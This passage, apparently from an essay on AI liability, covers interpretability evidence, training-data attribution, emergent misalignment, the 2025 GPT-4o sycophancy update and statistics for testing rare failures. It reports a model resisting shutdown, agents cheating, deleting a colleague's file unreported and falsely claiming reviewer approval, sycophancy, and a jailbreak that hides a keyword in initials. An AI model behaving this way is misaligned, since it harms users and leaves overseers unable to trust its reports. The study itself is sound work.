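On the versions trained to be hardest to audit, the tools succeeded 22 percent of the time on average. At that rate, a clean audit would lower the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour from 10 percent to about 8 percent. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. A positive finding is much stronger evidence than a clean audit, because anyone can confirm it by making the model misbehave.

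### What happens to the features when someone rewords the input

If a feature really stands for kidney disease, it should stay active when a user says the same thing in other words. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small open models. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word with several meanings in each, and reworded the text before it. A small rewording replaced one word with a synonym, and a full paraphrase came from a language model. They then compared the 20 strongest features for the chosen word before and after. Their measure of overlap is

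overlap = features in both lists / features in either list.

An overlap of 1 means that all 20 features stayed the same, and 0 means that none did. Ladner and Althoff computed the region of internal values that the rewordings span and searched it for the point where the features changed most, which goes beyond comparing pairs of sentences. That point may not correspond to a real sentence, so the results are close to a worst case. The table gives the overlap in the layer where it was lowest.

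| Model and replacement network | One synonym | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.21 |

An overlap of 0.27 means that eight or nine of the 20 features remained, and 0.05 means that about two did. One example sentence was a question about how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features for the word "culture" concerned biology. The search covered the region spanned by swaps as slight as "somebody" for "someone", and found a point there where all four had dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on those features could miss a dangerous request.

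A search can show that a feature may disappear but cannot prove that it will stay, so Ladner and Althoff calculated the full range of values that each feature could take anywhere in the region. A feature is certain to remain among the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can overtake it. They also calculated an upper limit on the difference between a replacement network's output and the model's own values. Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder to take this limit into account reduced the limit by about 90 percent, and the number of active features fell from about 74 to 14. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to remain there after rewording.

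Some of the instability comes from the model itself. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21 percent of the small rewordings, so even a perfectly faithful autoencoder would show some changes. GPT-2 is a very small model from 2019, and larger models may be more stable. Ladner and Althoff also cite work that raises more general doubts. Autoencoders trained on networks with random parameters received label-quality scores similar to those for trained networks, much as some saliency maps changed little when a network was randomised. Two autoencoders trained on the same model with the same data also learned different features, so two honest experts could report different features for the same output.

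How much rewording weakens an expert's testimony depends on what the expert wants to prove. In a case about a single output, the log records the exact words the user typed, and the expert can test the features for those words by intervening in the original model. Rewording matters more when the expert claims that the chatbot treats all users with kidney disease the same way, because that claim requires tests on many phrasings.

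### Does this make liability harder to assign?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that nobody can yet reliably explain model outputs. According to the report, researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to a specific output, and interpretability techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead if used incorrectly. The report adds that this makes it harder to assign liability when AI systems cause harm.

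Bengio and colleagues' scientific assessment fits the evidence, since even Anthropic's own researchers, with full access to the model, were satisfied with only a minority of their traces. The remark about liability is right for claims that depend on how one reply arose, but it applies less to breach and defect. Bengio and colleagues also say that computer scientists cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Random tests can still put bounds on the failure rate, which may be enough for a court to find a defect.

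They say harms are also hard to trace to design choices because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks. A court can address this problem, unlike the scientific one, by ordering disclosure.

### What an expert could say about the dose

The dosing case involves two of the known blind spots. The engineer found that the words about the man's kidneys had almost no effect on the dose in the reply. An expert would need to explain why the network did not use those words, which may depend on the attention pattern, and why no warning appeared, which may depend on inactive features. An attribution graph of the reply could easily show a path from the painkiller's name to the standard adult dose and nothing about kidneys.

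Researchers can get around this by comparing two conversations. Lindsey and colleagues studied one in which a user hid the key word of a dangerous request in the initials of other words, and the model began to comply before it refused. The graph for that conversation did not show why the refusal came late. After comparing it with the graph for a plain request, the researchers hypothesized that the model had not connected the hidden word with the request for instructions. When they activated a feature for that combination, the model could refuse at once.

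In the dosing case, suppose the chatbot gives a warning when the user writes "chronic kidney disease" but not when he writes "weak kidneys". The expert looks for features that are active only in the first conversation, then activates them in the second. In 10,000 runs of the man's own words, the dangerous dose appears 300 times without the change and 40 times with it. As a control, the expert activates unrelated features just as strongly, and the dose appears 290 times. The drop to 40 is therefore not a side effect of disturbing the network. If the change only ever prevents dangerous replies, the chance that it would have prevented this one is

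(300 − 40) / 300 ≈ 87 percent.

The expert could be much surer of some conclusions than of others.

| Statement | What supports it | How sure the expert could be |
|---|---|---|
| Activating these features cuts the dangerous dose from about 3 percent to 0.4 percent | Reruns of the original model | Very sure, with a margin of error that anyone can calculate |
| The features stand for kidney disease | Tests on many new texts, including rewordings | Fairly sure, if the features respond consistently |
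| The man got this dose because "weak kidneys" did not activate them enough | The reruns, the control and the tests of the label | Perhaps more likely than not, if all the results agree |
| Nothing else inside the network contributed | A complete account of the computation | Current methods cannot establish this |
| Careful training would have prevented the reply | Training records and retrained versions | The network alone cannot establish this |

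The last row matters most for negligence. Activating a feature by hand shows what an altered network would have written, but it doesn't show what a careful company's chatbot would have written. The trace can still suggest which retrained version to test, such as one trained on more examples of patients describing their illnesses informally.

The expert cannot do any of this through the chat window. The work requires the parameters of the exact version, the full conversation with its hidden instructions, permission to change features while the model runs, and a replacement network for that version. One free tracing program, *circuit-tracer* on PyPI, works only with a model for which someone has already trained transcoders. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list three supported models on the research site Neuronpedia, and the largest, Qwen3-4B, has about 4 billion parameters. For a company's private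 model, either the company supplies a replacement network or the claimant's expert has to train one on the company's computers.

Training a replacement network takes considerable money and effort, according to Ameisen and colleagues, but researchers can then use it for any number of prompts. Once they had the network, Lindsey and colleagues usually understood the overall structure of an attribution graph within one or two hours, though checking their understanding could take longer. A company that already has such tools for its own research would therefore find it hard to argue that tracing one reply is too much work.

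If the company wants to protect its trade secrets, the claimant's expert could specify the interventions and the company could run them on its own machines. The expert should then receive every result, including those for features that had no effect. The company should also disclose how many replacement networks it trained, because different networks can yield different features and the company would have a reason to pick the one that suits its case.

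## Can a harmful tendency be traced to training data or design choices?

An expert can learn what a careful company's chatbot would have written by changing just one of the company's choices, such as which examples it used or which answers it rewarded, and training the model again. The expert then counts the harmful replies from both versions. Drug trials similarly compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not, and can show that the drug damages the liver before anyone knows how.

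The result can bear on breach, defect and causation, and getting it doesn't require examining the network's internals. In the dosing case, the training team suspected two choices: the preference for short, confident answers and the shortage of examples about patients with other illnesses. But retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to identify the data responsible.

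### Estimating the effect of one training example

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made an output more likely. Its best-known tool is the influence function, an idea from 1970s statistics. It estimates how a model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. For a training example z and a measured quantity f, such as the probability of the dangerous dose,

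influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ),

where θ stands for the trained parameters and ℓ for the loss. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the rate at which the loss on z changes as each parameter changes. Together with the minus sign, it gives the direction in which z pushes the parameters.
- H, called the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the push into an estimated movement of the parameters. The movement is small where the other examples hold the parameters firmly in place.
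- ∇f(θ)ᵀ converts that movement into a change in f.

Suppose a model had only one parameter, with ∇f = 0.5, H = 2 and ∇ℓ = −4. The influence would be −0.5 × ½ × (−4) = 1. With 1,000 training examples, adding a second copy of z would raise the probability of the dangerous dose by about 1/1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. Removing z would lower it by about the same amount.

For a model with 10 billion parameters, the Hessian has 10²⁰ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to be shut down. For a small model, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one was about Anglican bishops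 after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the top passage was a story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was usually spread over many training passages, so removing one bad web page would rarely have changed a reply. A claimant will therefore usually do better to blame a whole category of data, or the decision to use it.

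The scores are estimates, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that for neural networks these estimates often don't match the real effect of retraining well. The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters, which rarely happens. Their study covered only pretraining, but the suspected choices in the dosing case concern post-training.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores against known causes. They removed every training sentence they could find with a certain property and trained a second model without those sentences, to confirm that the first had learned from them. Then they checked whether influence functions ranked the same sentences highest. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property. For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland,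 at most 35 percent did. Many of the other high-ranked sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. The models were small, and results may differ for larger ones. The researchers warn that wrong attributions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

Some newer methods are more accurate under the right conditions. *MAGIC* (2025) almost perfectly predicted the effect of removing 1 percent of the training data, though its predictions were weaker at 20 percent. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) built training data with known causes and found that repetition and distracting examples, both very common in real training data, consistently made attribution worse.

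The choice of training data attribution method can be abused, as it can with feature attribution. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. Attribution scores are best used to decide which data to remove in a retraining experiment.

### Finding the same words in the training data

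A simpler approach is to search the training data for phrases from the model's reply. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes all the training data. The largest of these models has 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. The program keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents that contain them. Because it looks phrases up in a sorted index, it takes less than five seconds for a reply of about 450 tokens.

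In the dosing case, such a search might find the chatbot's sentence about the maximum dose in a leaflet for healthy adults. That would be a useful lead, but Liu and colleagues caution against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. A failed search also proves little, because the program finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code was enough to stop the program from tracing longer passages to their source.

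A search of the training data is better evidence of what the company trained its model on. Suppose the post-training data contain 40,000 questions about doses and only 12 of them mention kidneys. A jury can understand that without any theory of how training examples influence a model's outputs. But most companies keep their training data secret, so the claimant would need a court order to search it.

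### Training again without the suspect data

Retraining comes closest to the but-for test, because it creates the model that would have existed without the suspected cause. The interpretability company Goodfire used retraining to investigate a fault that nobody had planted. One version of OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests. After the next stage of training, the model often complied if the request also included an instruction about format, such as a word limit. Each example in that stage paired an accepted answer with a rejected one, and the training made answers like the accepted one more likely.

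Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* ranked the 378,000 examples by how closely the difference between each example's two answers resembled the change in the model's behaviour, as measured by its internal activity. The researchers then repeated the training stage from the earlier version of the model with altered data.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
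| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked examples | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in the highest-ranked examples | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that had written the answers | 84% |

In many of the top examples, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. A court could judge this mistake without evidence about the inside of the network. Removing the examples did not hurt the model's scores in mathematics or following instructions, or make it refuse more harmless requests. The ranking cost about $30 in computing time, while a method based on influence functions cost about $320.

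Other tendencies are much harder to remove. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to filter out seven behaviours of a later OLMo model, including its habit of telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these behaviours, removing the 10 percent of examples that seemed most responsible worked no better than removing 10 percent at random. Most of the behaviours appeared even when they trained the model only on coding problems. They suspect that earlier training had already taught the model to act like a typical assistant, and that almost any further training brought this out. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception. To save money, they used a reduced form of training with 1 percent of the data, so full training might give different results.

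The researchers' methods did work when they knew the cause. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, which led it to give malicious answers on other subjects. They then used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained the model after each removal.

| How they chose the examples | Risky examples removed | Malicious answers after retraining |
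|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| A probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| A language model that read every example | 5,837 | 0% |

Even random removal lowered the rate, so an expert who reports that a model improved after filtering should also report the effect of random filtering. The probe caught only slightly more risky examples than the influence functions but had a much larger effect, perhaps because some bad examples do more damage than others. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports such differences in similar experiments.

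If removing one ingredient changes nothing, the company may still be responsible. Two ingredients may each be enough to cause the behaviour, just as either problem was enough for a refusal at the second bank. The expert would then have to remove both to see their effect.

The computing needed to trace a harmful tendency by retraining depends on how much of the training the expert must repeat. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* calls it prohibitive to check attributions to training data by retraining large models. But OLMo's pretraining used almost 3,000 times as much text as its post-training, so repeating only the post-training takes far less computing. This requires a copy of the model from just before post-training, which a claimant's lawyer should ask the company to preserve.

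### How bad advice on one subject affects others

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they trained one version of GPT-4o on correct answers, one on obviously wrong answers and one on subtly wrong answers, then gave every version the same 44 test prompts. The versions trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned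 and those trained on correct answers did not, so the wrong answers caused the change, not the subject or the extra training. When a user said they needed money fast and asked for ideas, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Others have found the same in models from different companies. For *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42 percent after training on good advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a larger model on risky financial data raised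 its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent.

The effect does not always occur. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training data were ordinary conversations, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment varied between questions and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicted where misalignment would appear.

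Wang and colleagues found it surprising that a model trained to write insecure code could become "generally evil". They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after the training. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it improved the answers of the misaligned versions. They propose that the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

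Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening one of them made 62 percent of an ordinary model's answers misaligned, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A training document can therefore closely resemble a harmful output without being enough to cause it.

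These experiments could affect which training data a claimant asks to see. In the dosing case, bad advice about money or cars might have contributed to the dangerous dose, so a request limited to medical examples could miss it. The company could have looked for such problems too. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the data were bad, a level at which ordinary tests detected no misalignment. But the researchers already knew which fault they were looking for, which made it easier to find. Repair also took little data, since 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers of a model trained on insecure code.

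### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that accidentally made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that the model told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. Families have since sued OpenAI over GPT-4o's replies to people in distress.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model's sycophancy to a combination of changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One rewarded the model for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users can prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited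 sycophancy.

The update also did well in the final tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the good results with users. It later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

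OpenAI's post is unusually frank evidence about a company's choices. It would matter most on the question of breach, because it records a warning and a decision to release anyway. It is weaker evidence of the technical cause, since OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and writes that the changes "may have played a part". The post does not report training a version without the thumbs-up signal, which would have tested the explanation.

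When two changes may cause harm together, tests need to remove each one from the combined model. Suppose harmful agreement appears in 1 percent of replies with neither change, 2 percent with either change alone, and 8 percent with both. Removing either change from the combined model would lower the rate from 8 to 2 percent, preventing three quarters of the harmful replies. Each change would then be a probable but-for cause of a harmful reply, even though each looked almost harmless on its own. OpenAI writes that it often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, so a claimant could ask for those versions and their results.

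### Can a safer version prove that the design was defective?

Where a court requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, a second version of the model can show that one was feasible. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that claimants have begun to blame sycophancy on training for engagement and to propose safer designs, such as firm refusals when a conversation turns to self-harm. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* predicts that judges and juries may examine the objectives a company trained its AI to optimise. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a federal claim for defective design of AI systems, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

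In the dosing case, the expert could start from the model as it was before post-training. One version would repeat the company's own training, and the other would drop the reward for short answers and add examples about patients with other illnesses. The expert would train each version several times with different seeds. Testing both versions on the same questions might give these results:

| | Company's version | Alternative |
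|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose for users with kidney disease | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Needless refusal for healthy users | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The company would point to the second row. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the balance of risk and usefulness as a traditional concern of product liability law, and a court could use the numbers to weigh the two. If 1 percent of a million users who ask about doses have kidney disease, the alternative would prevent 210 dangerous replies and cause 29,700 needless refusals, or about 141 refusals for each dangerous reply prevented. A court might well accept this many refusals if a refusal only sends someone to a pharmacist, but not if people give up on treatment they need.

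A fix can also do damage that nobody measured. Ai2 notes that training that improves a model overall might weaken a safeguard in a particular context. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in an internal version of GPT-4o without the usual safety training. The model sometimes gave dangerous advice to vulnerable users, and further training on harmless text written by people made this worse. The expert should therefore test the alternative for other harms, and the company should have to show that any side effect it claims is real.

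The man must still prove that the alternative would have protected him. By the same calculation as for the missing safety filter, it would have prevented at least

(3.0 − 0.9) / 3.0 = 70 percent

of the dangerous replies. If it also caused some new ones, it must have prevented even more of the old ones to reach the same rate.

But that is an average over all users with kidney disease. Suppose half of them write "chronic kidney disease" and the other half, like this man, write "weak kidneys". The company's version gives both groups the dangerous dose 3 percent of the time. The alternative never gives it to the first group but still gives it to the second 1.8 percent of the time, which produces the same average of 0.9 percent. For someone who wrote what he did, the figure is only

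(3.0 − 1.8) / 3.0 = 40 percent.

The man could then prove that a safer design existed, but he could not prove from these numbers alone that it would more likely than not have prevented his injury.

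## Can harmful outputs be predicted before a system is released?

Before releasing a system, a company has to estimate how often the system will produce harms that perhaps nobody has seen yet. By contrast, an expert who compares two versions of the chatbot after a user has been injured already knows which harm to look for.

### How many clean tests show that a failure is rare?

Suppose a system's failure rate for a certain harm is p. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every rate at which a clean run would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The limit is the rate at which

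(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n gives p ≈ 3 / n.

3,000 clean tests show only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin about 25 times as wide. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. A doctor who marked one reply a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A language model could do the marking, but if it wrongly flagged one safe reply in 1,000, someone would have to check 3,000 false alarms. If it missed dangerous replies, the test would wrongly appear clean.

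At a rate of 1 in a million, 10 million conversations can be expected to produce 10 harmful replies, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. The company can be nearly certain that some users will get a harmful reply, and can predict that there will probably be between 4 and 17, but it can't predict which users will get them.

The same arithmetic explains how a general test could miss the fault in the dosing case. If 1 percent of dosing questions come from people with kidney disease, a random test of 3,000 questions includes about 30 of them. Suppose the chatbot gives those users the dangerous dose 3 percent of the time and never gives it to anyone else. The chance that the test finds nothing is

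0.97³⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

A test one tenth the size, with 300 questions all from people with kidney disease, would have had only about a 0.01 percent chance of missing the problem. However, someone would have had to think of asking about kidneys.

### What a high benchmark score leaves out

Companies do much of their testing with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. The usual score is the share of questions a model gets right on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) instead measured how consistently models answer easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 groups of four questions, made up of an original and three close variants, and asked 18 models every question six times.

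From these answers they calculated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. This measure is strict. If a model gets one question wrong in one of its six attempts, four attempts picked from those six have only a one in three chance of all being correct. That one error cuts the group's score from 100 to 33 percent, even if the model always answers the other three questions correctly.

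Other tests cover AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, includes the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The table shows both kinds of result for five models.

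| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 answers | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon are almost equally accurate, but Neon cheated about seven times as often. A company therefore can't infer the rate of one kind of failure from its model's score on another. The differences in cheating rates also weaken any argument that cheating is unavoidable in AI agents, since some agents on the market rarely cheat. But Gray Swan's cheating test has only 25 scenarios, and customers may give agents quite different tasks.

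The accuracy figures also don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one older model had got wrong and at least three of four people could answer. Individual people were right 90.8 percent of the time on the original questions, so the best models made fewer mistakes than a person working alone with pen and paper.

A model's errors are easier to predict when they fall on the same questions each time. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70 percent of the time. It did much better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. A tester who asks one of those questions will find the fault at once and can reproduce it. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed. The rest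 came from questions that it failed only sometimes, and a single try can easily miss those failures.

Testers also can't rely on their own sense of what is difficult. People were least accurate on logical deduction puzzles, which the models almost always solved. The models often miscounted objects, though counting was one of the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 question types, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

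### Testers who try to cause the harm

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Gray Swan, which runs public red-teaming competitions with prizes, reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people to break the safeguards of 26 models. Only 2.8 percent of the attempts worked, and about 26 percent of the participants succeeded at least once. In the November 2026 competition, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

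These numbers suggest that a small team can easily miss a weakness. If each tester had the same 26 percent chance of success, a team of five would find nothing 22 percent of the time. A company that cites its red teaming should say how many people took part, how long they had and what they tried.

Red teaming, the deliberate search for harmful outputs, can show that an output is possible, but it does not measure how often ordinary users will get it. Language models can write attacks much faster than people. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a deliberate search can find outputs so rare that no user would see them, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

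The company in the dosing case needed testers who wrote like patients, because the man who used the system was not attacking it. A red team that spent its time asking for poison recipes would have learned nothing about how the system would answer his question.

### Forecasting from a small test to a large release

Most tests record only whether each reply was harmful, which wastes information. A question with a 3 percent chance of drawing a dangerous reply will look safe 97 percent of the time if a tester asks it once. If the tester asks it 100 times, the dangerous reply will appear at least once with a probability of 95 percent. Jones and colleagues use such probabilities to forecast what will happen when far more people use a model:

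1. Collect a sample of questions, say 1,000, of the kind that users will ask.
2. For each question, estimate the probability p that the model's reply will contain the harmful content. Testers can ask repeatedly and count, or read off the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful text, which is cheaper.
3. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
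4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share s of questions that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log s = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the worst of n questions, set s to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous 1 percent of questions in a test each have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the harmful reply, and the most dangerous 0.1 percent each have at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is three quarters.

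| Number of questions | −log p | Forecast for the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

The testers might have seen no harmful replies if they had asked each of these questions once. But they can tell from the forecast that at least one of 100,000 users will probably ask a question that draws the harmful reply about 2 percent of the time.

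Harm can also build up without any especially dangerous question. The chance of at least one harmful reply to n questions is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 users each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance that at least one of them gets one is about 86 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time.

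Across all the sizes and models tested, that share was 72 percent. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. For the chance of at least one harmful reply in a whole release, forecasts from 1,000 requests had an average error of a factor of about 20. An error that large could make a 40 percent chance of harm look like 2 percent. A low forecast is therefore poor grounds for releasing a system, though a high one is still a good reason to investigate.

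Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller test with complete replies, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts. The largest simulated release was only 1,000 times the size of the test, while real releases can be millions of times larger. The requests in the test and the simulated release also came from the same source, but real users don't all write like the tester.

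### Releasing to a few users first

A company can test a new version on real questions by giving it to a small share of its users. If the service handles 10 million conversations a month and 1 percent of them go to the new version, the test covers 100,000 conversations a month. A failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 will occur about ten times in that sample, but one with a rate of 1 in a million has only about a 10 percent chance of occurring at all.

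A company can learn only from the failures it notices. If a chatbot's advice causes a man's kidneys to fail after a week, he may never go back and tell the chatbot. Counting complaints or thumbs-up ratings will miss such cases. Users may also like a flawed system, as those who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 did. The company has to read a sample of the conversations or have a program search them for specific dangers.

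*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions of real work by agents that write software and found that the agents misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of the sessions. Some agents, for example, falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If the sessions were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points, so a company with access to its own logs has little excuse for not knowing a rate of this size.

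Jones and colleagues suggest combining monitoring with their forecasts. The company would keep estimating how likely the most dangerous real questions are to produce harmful outputs, and forecast how much longer it could continue the release at low risk. Using real questions also makes the test less likely to differ from actual use. Early users still bear the risk that the company is measuring, so a staged release limits the number of injuries but doesn't prevent the first one.

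### Why a good test result may not carry over

Any of these estimates can become inaccurate through distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was tested on. For example, testers may write tidy questions in standard medical terms, while patients make spelling mistakes, leave out their diagnosis or describe it in their own words. Users also find new uses for a model after its release, and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working.

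Small changes in a question's wording can determine whether a model fails. Each of the 12 best models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed only one of the four variants in most of the question groups where it failed at all. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models answered that variant wrongly in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three in only 11 of 324. A tester who left out that variant would have concluded that the models could do the task.

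In about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail or a false premise. For example, when one condition of a well-known riddle was altered, it gave the solution to the original. The reply in the dosing case looks similar, since the standard adult dose is the right answer to the more common question. Testers could look for this fault by taking ordinary questions and adding one fact that should change the answer.

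Test results also depend on a model's settings. Many models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its score for getting all 16 answers right fell from 80.5 to 63.1 percent. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, it fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent. If a company tests its chatbot at high effort and then runs it at low effort to save money, the tests may not predict how the released chatbot will behave.

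Kelly and colleagues used single questions, but many people talk to a chatbot for hours. If each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with 50 replies has a nearly 5 percent chance of containing at least one harmful reply. The rate may also change during a conversation, because the model's earlier mistakes become part of the input. The number of possible conversations grows so quickly with length that testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

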